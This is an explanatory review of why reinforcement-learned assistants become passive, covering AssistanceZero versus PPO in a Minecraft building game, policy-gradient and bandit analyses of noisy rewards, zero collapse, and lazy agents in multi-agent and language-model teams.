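Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed to place and break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small and did not include a PPO assistant, but it shows that an assistant that could not see the house could still give useful help.

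Videos from Laidlaw and colleagues show how the assistant helped. In one, the assistant has built the stone walls a block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps remove the rest. In another, it continues a roof that the person has started, so the person can work elsewhere.

### Why separate prediction might help

In theory, an assistant can work out the goal first and then choose an action without doing any worse, because its best action depends on the past only through what the assistant currently believes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) cites this classic result in extending assistance games to conversation.

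A PPO assistant that stops placing blocks gets no more practice at placing them, but AssistanceZero can keep improving because it trains a separate predictor. The predictor learns from every episode, even one in which the assistant does nothing, because the person keeps building and the training labels give the correct block for every position in the grid. It can improve until some placement has a better than even chance of being right, at which point that placement has a positive expected reward and the search can select it.

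Without memory, AssistanceZero scored −0.6 percent, no better than a typical PPO assistant. This fits the idea that its gains come from inferring which house the person is building from their past moves.

But AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several other ways. It looks ahead, and its search chooses a kind of action before choosing the cell and block type, which simplifies a choice among 20,000 options. Its published settings imply about 8 million steps of new experience, compared with PPO's 5 million. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

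One result also counts against the simplest version of the argument. Laidlaw and colleagues gave some PPO assistants an extra loss for predicting the house, much like AssistanceZero's. With this loss, the best PPO assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. Learning to predict the goal was evidently not enough when nothing made the assistant use the prediction.

### Similar failures and later work

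*ColorGrid* described a similar collapse in a simpler game in January 2025, six months before *AssistanceZero* appeared at a conference. A leader and a follower move around a 32 × 32 grid and collect blocks of three colours. One colour earns points for both players, and the other two lose them points. Only the leader knows which colour earns points, and it changes from time to time. The researchers trained the follower with a version of PPO under three sets of rewards.

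| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a random block | Variance | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | 5.6 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | 2.0 | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.9 | To avoid all blocks |

The follower gave up when the rewards for random blocks varied least and was most active when they varied most. The average reward therefore seems to matter more here than the noise, although each row comes from a single training run. A scripted follower that went for the colour the leader had last collected beat all three trained followers, so the information needed to help was available and inaction was not warranted.

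The collapse also happened when both players knew the goal. When the researchers told them the right colour and trained them together with the lowest rewards, the pair averaged −0.7 points. They averaged 48.8 points when the penalty for wrong colours started at zero and rose gradually. A gradual penalty was not enough to prevent the collapse when the goal was hidden. In one such experiment, the follower explored while mistakes carried no penalty, then stopped collecting blocks as the penalty rose.

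*AssistanceZero* has had little independent checking. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announced a public Minecraft assistant that is based on the same set-up and trains on recordings of its users' games. The company gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps, so the demonstration is not a replication.

Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that an assistant can succeed despite hidden goals and shared rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues devised algorithms for repeated games that bring the human and assistant's average result toward at least 63 percent of what the best joint plan would have earned. The guarantee requires the human to also follow a prescribed learning algorithm, whereas the simulated person in Minecraft never adapts to the assistant.

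Goal inference can go wrong in the other direction, towards confident mistakes. In a small block-building example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* considers a robot that interprets each human move as if the person were working alone. The person wants one of two shapes. Only one next move suits the shape they want, but that move would suit the other shape as well. If the robot initially gives the true shape a probability b, seeing this move can raise that probability to at most

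$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is 0.3, the limit is 0.46, so the robot still favours the wrong shape, and nothing the person does next can stop it from building it. The proposed remedy is for the robot to interpret each move as one chosen by a person trying to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would have chosen a move that suits only that shape, so the ambiguous move identifies the true shape. In games where every goal can be identified this way, the robot learns the goal in one step and can calculate its best response without trial and error.

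*MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers in another construction game, notes that guessing late limits how much they can help, while guessing wrong early can lead to a large penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying assistance games to chat models, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the conversation completed it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes similar training, in which the judges see a summary of the user's intent that is hidden from the assistant. As in the building game, the assistant works with an active partner whose goal it can't see. But a chat model is already competent when this training begins, so its early attempts are less likely to lose points on average.

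### Applying the four tests

Taking no action probably earned more reward than the average attempt early in training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the collapse this way, and the *ColorGrid* results fit that explanation, but only the missing reward records could confirm it.

We don't know whether the PPO assistant could build if forced to act, because none of the reported runs blocked the no-op. The PPO versions that stayed active mostly did badly, so doing nothing may have been the best option for an assistant with so little skill. The passivity still came from training, because AssistanceZero's network received the same information about the game and had the same basic design as the original PPO assistant, and it built more than a quarter of the house without any search during the test.

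The PPO assistant became inactive during reward training. It had no demonstrations to copy and no instructions to be careful, and the entropy bonus pushed it to try many actions at first. The imitation assistants' inaction came instead from their training examples and from the way they chose moves.

Two experiments with PPO could help settle whether noise keeps the assistant from building. The first would replace the noisy reward for each placement with its expected value, 2p − 1, using a trained predictor's estimate of p. If the assistant then started building, that would suggest noise was the cause, provided the predictor is accurate. The second would keep the noisy rewards but show the assistant the house the predictor expects. If the assistant then started building, the main difficulty would be inferring the goal.

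A trained AssistanceZero network already contains the predictor that both experiments need. PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page lists commands in the released code for training AssistanceZero and the imitation assistants, but none for the PPO assistant. Anyone who wants to reproduce the PPO assistant's failure would have to set up its training from the published settings.

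## How noisy rewards lead a learner to avoid acting

Random reward errors that average to zero don't change the average policy-gradient update, so noise alone doesn't favour one action over another. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the passivity of their PPO assistant to noisy rewards, but if learners choose the null action when rewards are noisy, something else must bias them towards it.

### The average update

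Consider an assistant that acts with probability p and otherwise takes the null action. Acting earns a random reward R with average m, and the null action earns 0. Training adjusts a single number z, which sets the probability of acting:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the assistant acts, a policy gradient with step size η changes z by ηR(1 − p). When it does nothing, the reward is 0 and z stays where it is. The average change is therefore

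$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = p \cdot \eta\,(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \eta\, p(1-p)\,m$$

Subtracting a baseline would leave this average unchanged.

The formula contains the average reward but not the spread of rewards. A block placement that earns 1 six times in ten and −1 otherwise gets the same average update as one that always earns 0.2. *Small steps no more* (2025) states that, for any number of actions, the average update computed from noisy samples equals the update computed from the true average rewards.

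In practice, reward errors often don't average out to zero. If an automatic checker reverses its verdict in a share f of cases, the average reward shrinks from m to (1 − 2f)m. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when GRPO is used on answers that are either right or wrong, the direction of learning depends only on whether the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A poor checker that is still better than chance slows learning, one at chance produces no systematic change, and one worse than chance trains the model towards wrong answers.

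PPO and GRPO also depart from the simple formula, because they limit how far an action's probability can move in one round. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the upper limit makes a policy less varied even when the rewards are purely random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some credit the limit with improvements they saw after training on random rewards, while others found that such training doesn't consistently help and can do harm. Both papers are about language models that solve reasoning problems. If the effect is real, it could make an already common null action more common, but it wouldn't explain how the action became common in the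 first place.

### When early attempts lose points

Untrained attempts mostly fail, which pushes the learner toward not acting. Suppose an assistant gets nine placements in ten wrong, with a reward of 1 for a correct placement and −1 for a wrong one. Its average reward per attempt is m = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. At p = 0.5 the average update is −0.2η, so the assistant acts less often. A fixed reward of −0.8 per attempt, with no noise, would have the same effect.

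The retreat is reasonable while the assistant lacks skill, but it does harm later. Suppose seven attempts in ten would now succeed, so that acting is worth +0.4. The average update would be 0.1η at p = 0.5 but only about 0.004η at p = 0.01, or 25 times weaker. The probability itself recovers even more slowly, about 640 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, because a given change in z has less effect on p when p is close to zero. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same squared factor, p²(1 − p)², in GRPO. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which reduces the 640 to about 130 if the checker makes no mistakes.

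With a step size of 0.1, the average rise from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 2,700 updates, of which about 2,400 are needed to reach 0.1. Starting from 0.001, the rise to 0.5 takes about 25,000 updates.

Noise makes this recovery unreliable. Suppose the assistant has 500 opportunities between updates to try the placement that succeeds six times in ten. At p = 0.5 it makes about 250 attempts, and the chance that they lose points overall is below one in a thousand. At p = 0.01 it makes about five attempts, which lose points overall almost a third of the time. The average update still favours acting, but many individual updates make the assistant less likely to act.

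So far the assistant's skill has improved by itself, whereas in practice it improves through attempts. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let training adjust q through a second number, w, in the same way that it adjusts p through z. The expected return is p(2q − 1), and the average updates are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\,p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = 2\eta\,p\,q(1-q)$$

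Both contain the factor p, so an assistant that acts less also learns the task more slowly. Acting starts to pay only when q passes 0.5. For small steps, dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

$$z + e^{z} - \frac{1}{2q(1-q)}$$

stays constant along the average path. This gives the lowest value that p reaches before acting starts to pay. For an assistant that begins by acting half the time:

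| Success rate at the start | Lowest probability of acting |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

The rewards in this calculation contain no noise, yet an assistant that starts with a 5 percent success rate ends up acting about once in 1,900 opportunities. A real network uses the same parameters for many decisions, so the table shows how steep the effect can be and doesn't predict any particular assistant's behaviour. The result fits *ColorGrid*, where the follower gave up only under the one set of rewards that made a random block lose points.

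In theory, a learner that has come to avoid acting can always recover. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options. They proved that under plain policy-gradient updates, the probability of any action shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates so far, so the learner never stops trying any action for good. *Small steps no more* extends the result to any constant step size and shows that the learner eventually settles on the best action, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. But these results don't limit how long this takes, so a training run may end before the learner recovers.

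A puzzle experiment shows how much a limited training budget matters. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million scripted games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the scripted games showed this switch, then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding them only for getting out of the room.

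When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, the models learned to make it in nine out of ten runs with small groups. When it appeared in one of every 232 or less often, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Training kept rewarding the key, which still usually worked, and cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

A model learns to switch from a GRPO group only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of such groups before training and found that it predicted whether a run would learn the switch. The chance was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The switch in this puzzle was from the hammer to the key, not to inaction,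 so the experiment is evidence about rare actions in general. It suggests estimating how many successes training is likely to contain before concluding that an assistant that seldom acts cannot learn to act.

### The hot stove effect

Another problem affects learners that estimate the value of each action. Once they avoid an action, they stop correcting their estimate of it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner will retry an action it overrates and correct the estimate, but it will avoid an action it underrates, so that error remains. The resulting bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar actions.

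Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example of a learner that tends to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. The learner first tries the option twice, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those two payoffs average above zero, it tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Its estimate is the average of all the payoffs it saw. Across many such learners, the estimates average −0.141, although the true value is 0, and 58.7 percent of them are negative.

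For example, suppose the first two results average +1. Ten more tries dilute that average to an expected final estimate of 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two results average −1, one more try dilutes that average only to an expected −2/3.

Here, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 5 lowers the average estimate to −0.705, five times as far below the truth. Denrell proved that some bias of this kind arises for any distribution of payoffs whenever better early results lead to more tries. Updating correctly by Bayes' rule only partly removes the bias. Learners that do so are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of them still end up with estimates below their prior mean.

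Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner is then slower to abandon an option after bad luck. But it also stays longer with options that are bad. A learner can also avoid the bias by learning about actions without taking them, as AssistanceZero's predictor does.

### A learner that avoids fair bets

In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved a version of this idea for ε-greedy, one of the simplest learning algorithms. It records the average reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. When ε-greedy repeatedly chooses between a sure 0 and a fair bet that pays 1 or −1, the probability that it chooses the sure 0 approaches one over time, even though both options have the same expected value.

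The theorem requires the exploration rate ε to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring. The safe action must always give the same reward, and no other action may have a higher average reward. The risky rewards must be symmetric, and either continuous or equal to ±1. In simulations, the learner still avoided risk when the rewards were asymmetric. When the safest action's reward also varied a little, the learner preferred that action but did not choose it exclusively.

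The proof tracks the running total of rewards from the bet. While the total is positive, the learner bets in almost every round, so the total changes quickly. Once the total is negative, the learner bets only when it explores. With ε = 0.02 and two actions, it then bets in one round in a hundred, so the total stays negative for longer than it stays positive.

For the total to be positive late in training, it must have stayed above zero through every bet since it last crossed zero. The chance that a fair sequence of n bets does this is about

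$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

or 5.6 percent for 100 bets and 0.56 percent for 10,000. As training continues, the last crossing recedes into the past and the chance goes to zero.

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action. If the learner bets with probability 0.01, the total changes a hundredth as often as if it always bet, but each reward counts ten times as much. Because 0.01 × 10² = 1, the variance per round is the same however often the learner bets. They prove that this learner chooses the two actions equally often in the long run if exploration doesn't fade too fast.

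Dividing by the probability itself gives an unbiased estimate of the reward, but it overcorrects. The variance per round becomes 0.01 × 100² = 100, and in simulations the learner came to prefer the bet. The square-root correction also failed when a third, worse action was added to a simulation.

The other correction is optimism. The learner adds a bonus to its estimate for action a,

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}}$$

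where N_a(t) is the number of times it has tried the action by round t. The bonus is large for neglected actions, so the learner returns to them. This works for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. With ρ = 0.02, the bonus was too small to help.

The theorem doesn't by itself explain learned passivity, because it covers the case where acting and doing nothing are equally good on average, and inaction is warranted then. If acting is better, an ε-greedy learner eventually learns to act, but this can take a long time. In one simulation, the risky action gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, and the learner still avoided it for a long stretch before switching to it. An assistant whose training stopped during that stretch would be passive even though acting was better on average.

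The theorem also does not apply to deep policy gradients, which keep no running average for each action. In the two-action model at the start of this section, a fair bet has m = 0, so the average change in z is zero. Random changes in z shift p slightly because p is a nonlinear function of z, but for small steps the average shift is towards one half. The preference for safety comes from how ε-greedy estimates values.

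### The boring areas trap

Q-learning, another method based on value estimates, can lead an agent to abandon a clearly better action. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues gave Q-learning agents two arms to pull. The right arm gave an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left arm always gave 0. The agents started with the correct values and pulled the right arm. Over time, all of them switched to the left arm, and none switched back.

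Vivanti and colleagues call this the boring areas trap. Their agents gave each new result a weight of 5 percent, so their estimates never settled. If we ignore future rewards, such an estimate typically strays about 0.4 from the true average of 1. Over thousands of pulls, it will almost certainly fall below 0 at some point, and the agent then switches to the left arm. The reward there is never lower than the agent expects, so only exploration can bring it back, and the agents explored less and less.

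Their remedy was to add random errors that averaged zero to the left arm's rewards, which made its estimate fluctuate too. Most of 100 agents then ended up pulling the right arm. This complicates test 3, which is whether less noise restores action. This type of learner avoids acting because acting is noisier than doing nothing, so adding noise to the null action can also help.

### Baselines and step size

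Policy-gradient learners can get stuck even when rewards aren't noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three actions whose rewards were fixed at 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions cause large updates. At first it chose the worst action 88 percent of the time and the best one less than 1 percent of the time.

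They first calculated the baseline that gives the updates the lowest variance, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which give exactly the same variance as each other. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action, but with the lower one, the policies quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with the lowest-variance baseline also got stuck on that action.

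An action becomes more likely when it earns more than the baseline. With a low baseline, almost any result counts as a success, so the learner repeats whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, most results count as failures, so the learner keeps trying other actions.

Their simplest example closely resembles an assistant that has become able to help. The good action earns a reward of 1, the other earns 0, and the baseline is fixed at −1. Because 0 is still above the baseline, each time the learner picks the worse action, it becomes more likely to pick it again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the learner got stuck on the worse action in 5 percent of runs with the smallest step, 14 percent with the middle one and 22 percent with the largest. Chung and colleagues proved that, with any fixed negative baseline, the natural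 policy gradient has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. The plain policy gradient can't get stuck permanently in this problem, but in their experiments it could stay near the worse action for a long time.

Most training uses a baseline that tracks the policy's current average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that such a baseline, with a suitable step size, lets the natural policy gradient find the best action. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so that sampling the same action several times in a row no longer drives its probability rapidly towards one. It doesn't work by reducing variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

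In practice a network has to learn the baseline, and its estimate can lag behind the assistant's current performance. If early attempts lost points and the baseline still reflects those losses, doing nothing will look better than expected. That could make an assistant settle on doing nothing just as its attempts begin to gain points. This is an inference from the experiments with fixed baselines, and neither paper tests a lagging one.

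Chung and colleagues found similar behaviour in a longer task, a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. When they set the baseline 1 below the lowest-variance baseline, the agent settled on a way of moving that never reached a goal in time, so its return was zero. The researchers computed the exact value of every action, so the updates contained no reward noise, and the only randomness came from which actions the agent tried.

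One fix is to choose actions during training with a separate rule that tries everything often enough, then correct the updates for the difference between that rule and the learner's own policy. Chung and colleagues proved that this leads to the best action with any bounded baseline, if the probability of trying each action at step t shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. An assistant would have to act fairly often during training, even after its own policy had become unlikely to act.

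Step size matters for noisy rewards too, and the safe range depends on the gap Δ between the average rewards of the best action and the next best. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a version of the policy gradient that learns continuously instead of in separate steps. It proves a bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the training time if the step size is at most of the order of Δ² divided by that logarithm. The bound is inversely proportional to the step size, so halving the gap divides the largest step size the proof covers by four and multiplies the bound at that step size by four.

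With only two actions, the requirement is milder. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a result by Baudry and colleagues that a step size proportional to the gap is small enough in this case. Larger steps still lead to the best action eventually, according to *Small steps no more*, but the losses along the way can be much greater.

### Zero collapse

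In most of the examples so far, the learner started out badly. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) describes learners that improved at first and then stopped earning anything.

Researchers trained a program to bid in auctions against a rival that always bid 5. Each episode had five auctions. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, and at the end of the episode the program received the value of what it had won. The highest possible score was 25, which required bidding just above 5 every time. If the program always bid below 5, it won nothing, paid nothing and scored 0.

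The program started by bidding around 10, so it won but paid too much. Training lowered the bids and the reward rose. But the best bids were just above 5, and if an update pushed most bids below that, nearly every episode scored 0 and the program rarely saw a win that could raise its bids again. With a basic policy gradient and no baseline, a batch in which every reward is 0 produces no update.

The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds. They tested REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with and without a learned baseline. They also tested an *actor-critic* method, in which a second network (the critic) estimates future rewards and the policy learns from those estimates.

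With fixed step sizes and the original network, REINFORCE failed in all 18 runs, and the baseline made no visible difference. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, every run improved briefly and then collapsed. At 10⁻⁶, two-thirds of the runs collapsed and the rest stayed at a low reward. At 10⁻⁵, none reached a useful reward. The actor-critic runs all collapsed early at 10⁻⁷ and improved substantially before collapsing at 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁹, they learned slowly and had not collapsed after 500 rounds of training, though they might have collapsed later.

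Kumar and colleagues then tried two main remedies. One rescales every update so that the network's parameters can't move more than a set distance. The other replaces the network's output function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one called softplus.

| Treatment | REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size, original output | 0 of 18 runs kept a high reward | 3 of 9 |
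| Limited updates | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Smooth output | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Both | 17 of 18 | 5 of 9 collapsed after improving |

A "high" reward here means an average of at least 5 over the last 100 rounds, so it includes some runs that were still far from the maximum. The runs with only the smooth output used the same step sizes as the untreated runs, and both lasted 500 rounds. The runs with limited updates, alone or combined with the smooth output, lasted 1,000 rounds, and each of these two treatments had its own range of settings. The rows therefore don't rank the remedies precisely, but they show that both helped REINFORCE far more reliably than they helped the actor-critic method.

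A learned baseline helped in a narrower range. With the smooth output and a step size of 10⁻⁵, it prevented most of the sudden drops in reward that REINFORCE had without it, but at 10⁻⁴ it didn't prevent failure. Starting with bids above 5 gave the program some wins to learn from, but didn't by itself prevent a later collapse (first row of the table).

The actor-critic method had another fault. Shortly before one collapse, the researchers compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy would actually earn. In the case they examined, a bid just below 5 was worth about 10 and a bid just above 5 about 15, but the critic estimated about 0 and −5. Because it ranked the two bids in the wrong order, it pushed the policy towards losing bids. Smaller updates would only slow this shift.

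The rival never changed its bid, so the only noise in the rewards came from tied bids and the program's own random choices. The collapse came from a combination of oversized updates, unreliable estimates and a region where nothing the program did changed its score. The Minecraft assistant wasn't in such a region, because even when passive it could gain or lose a point with its next block. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing whether PPO's limit on policy changes would prevent zero collapse.

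### From simple learners to assistants

The proofs in this area cover learners that face the same choice repeatedly, with average rewards that stay fixed. An assistant faces a new situation at every step, its skill changes as it trains, and one network handles all its decisions. The proofs don't establish that such a network, trained with PPO, must become passive under noisy rewards, or that it must recover if it does.

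Simulations cover somewhat more realistic cases, but the Q-learning, grid and auction experiments all used a single learner with no partner and no hidden goal. The puzzle experiment suggests what may happen when one network handles many situations. Of 210 runs that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied at different levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules and 53 for all nine. If acting generalizes in the same way, an assistant may become passive in every situation at once, including those where it could already have helped.

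The most plausible explanation of why an assistant becomes passive is therefore an inference. Early attempts lose points, so training makes the assistant try less often. With few attempts, its skill improves slowly and the updates that favour acting become weak. Noise also makes those few updates unreliable, and a badly chosen step size or baseline can make the problem worse.

This account differs in two predictions from the claim that noise is the main cause. First, an assistant whose early attempts lose points should become passive even if its rewards aren't noisy. Second, an assistant that is already competent when reward training begins, as most chat models are, should keep acting under noisy rewards as long as acting scores higher on average than doing nothing.

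## Shared rewards and partners that stop contributing

When two agents share one reward, each has to learn how much of it came from its own actions, a problem called *credit assignment*. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with one agent that does something useful while its teammate does something unhelpful. Both receive the same reward, which doesn't show whose action earned it. The Minecraft assistant had a partner whose behaviour stayed fixed. If the partner is learning too, the value of the assistant's actions keeps changing.

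### How a partner hides an assistant's contribution

The block placement in the earlier examples earns 0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.96. For that average to be two standard errors above zero, the assistant needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times \text{variance}}{\text{average}^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.96}{0.04} = 96$$

placements. If a partner's moves add unpredictable variance of 10 to the same reward, the number rises to 4 × 10.96 / 0.04 = 1,096. Even this assumes that the assistant knows what its partner earns on average. If it doesn't, it has to compare the rewards when it places a block with the rewards when it does nothing, which takes about 2,096 examples of each.

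Long tasks also make an agent's contribution harder to see. Suppose a team succeeds about half the time. Detecting the effect of a decision that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points takes about 200 runs with that decision and 200 without it. If the decision raises the chance by only one point, it takes about 20,000 of each. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of language models, notes that most academic experiments use runs of 10 to 100 steps, while one commercial system coordinates up to 4,000. Methods that assign credit well in the experiments may therefore do worse in practice.

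A baseline can remove some of the partner's noise. Suppose 7 of the partner's 10 units of variance come from the situation, such as how much of the house is left to build, 2 come from the partner's choice of action, and 1 comes from luck. An ordinary baseline, which depends only on the situation, removes 7 units and reduces the number of placements needed from 1,096 to 396. A baseline that also depends on the partner's action removes 9 units and reduces the number to 196. Neither can remove the variance from luck or from the assistant not knowing whether its own block is right.

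Neither baseline changes the average update if it doesn't depend on the assistant's own action. If the assistant fetches a block and the partner then places it, a baseline that includes the partner's move would remove the assistant's credit for fetching the block.

### Estimating what one agent contributed

A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if one agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. A *counterfactual baseline* compares the agent's action with its own usual behaviour instead:

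$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid s)\, Q(s, a', a_{-i})$$

Q is the expected return when agent i takes action a_i and its partners take the actions a_{-i}. The sum is the expected return if agent i had picked its action at random from its own policy while its partners took the same actions.

Suppose the partner's move is worth 5, and the assistant can either place a block worth 0.2 on average or do nothing. If it places a block a quarter of the time, the baseline is 5.05. The partner's 5 then cancels out, leaving an advantage of 0.15 for placing the block and −0.05 for doing nothing. With doing nothing as the default, the difference rewards would be 0.2 and 0.

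Both methods need information about events that didn't happen. Calculating a difference reward requires working out what the team would have earned otherwise. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) points out that this can be impractical because it requires knowledge of the whole system's state. A counterfactual baseline needs a critic that observes every agent's actions during training and estimates Q for the alternatives. If an agent has almost stopped acting, the critic has little experience for estimating the value of acting, much as in the hot stove effect.

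For language models, trying out the alternatives requires generating long texts again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says this direct approach takes too much computation and estimates the baseline mostly from text the models have already produced. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes restarting a team from the same point in its transcript and continuing with a different message. Developers can restart a conversation this way with a simulated user, but not with a real one.

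A simpler option is to reward each agent only for what it does itself. In Minecraft, this removed the noise that the person's moves added to the assistant's reward, but the assistant was still far from useful. This method can also remove the reward for helping. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a task in which one chef supplies what another chef places. When only the chef who placed the item was rewarded, the supplier got no reward for supplying it, and the team's return fell by about 65 points, to 0.4.

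### The lazy agent problem

Sometimes one agent learns to do the work while its teammate does almost nothing. Sunehag and colleagues named this the *lazy agent problem*. In their explanation, once one agent has learned something useful, the other agent's exploration interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages the other agent from trying. Their example is a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

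In the maze game Fetch, two agents carry items along a corridor. The team earns 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for delivering it, so a skilled agent earns 8 per round trip. Suppose a beginner completes one trip in ten, which adds 0.8 points on average, but blocks the corridor and ruins a quarter of its skilled partner's trips, which loses 2. Its exploration lowers the team's reward by 1.2 points on average, so it learns to stay out of the way. If its partner were also a beginner who completed one trip in ten, the blocking would lose only 0.2 points. Exploring would then add 0.6 on average, and the agent would keep practising.

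Perfect credit assignment wouldn't solve this problem. The beginner does lower the team's reward, and its exact difference reward would be a loss of 1.2. Practice has value because two skilled agents could earn more than one, but the reward doesn't include that value. In that respect the lazy agent resembles the single learner whose early attempts lose points, except that the size of its loss depends on its partner's skill.

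Sunehag and colleagues compared several designs on seven tasks, with ten runs each. One used a single network to control both agents, and another let each agent learn separately from the team's reward. Their method, value decomposition, also trains on the team's reward, but it estimates the team's return as a sum, Q₁ + Q₂, in which each term depends only on what one agent has seen and done. Value decomposition performed much better than the other two designs.

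Value decomposition didn't always prevent laziness. In Fetch with a single corridor, one agent still stopped contributing unless both used the same network weights. When agents share weights, each can use what the other learns, so neither can fall far behind. This fits the explanation that laziness comes from a gap in skill. Sharing weights caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

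In their abstract, Sunehag and colleagues attribute laziness to agents seeing only part of the game, while Du and colleagues attribute it to agents being unable to tell what they contributed. Confusion over credit seems less likely to be the only cause, because laziness also appeared when one network controlled both agents and so had access to both agents' actions.

### Language models that leave the work to a partner

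Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two language model agents solve mathematics problems together. The agents take turns, with a planner breaking the problem into steps and a worker carrying them out. Both are the same model with different instructions, and both learn from one reward for the final answer.

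In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner did the calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520. The worker returned a blank message and then repeated the planner's answer. A pair trained with the researchers' method got the correct answer, 1,260, after the worker counted the letters.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent contributed by blocking the model's attention to one message and using the KL divergence to calculate how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. They compared four versions on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

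| Version | Problems solved | Worker's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 75.0% | Substantial |
| After ReMA training | 74.4% | Much lower than the planner's |
| ReMA, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6% | Higher, but still below the untrained worker's |
| Trained with their method | 78.4% | Increased during training |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 percent is only three problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence of harm. The worker's loss of influence is stronger evidence, since its influence rose slightly during ReMA training and then fell almost to zero. But influence isn't the same as usefulness, because a wrong answer can also change what the partner writes next.

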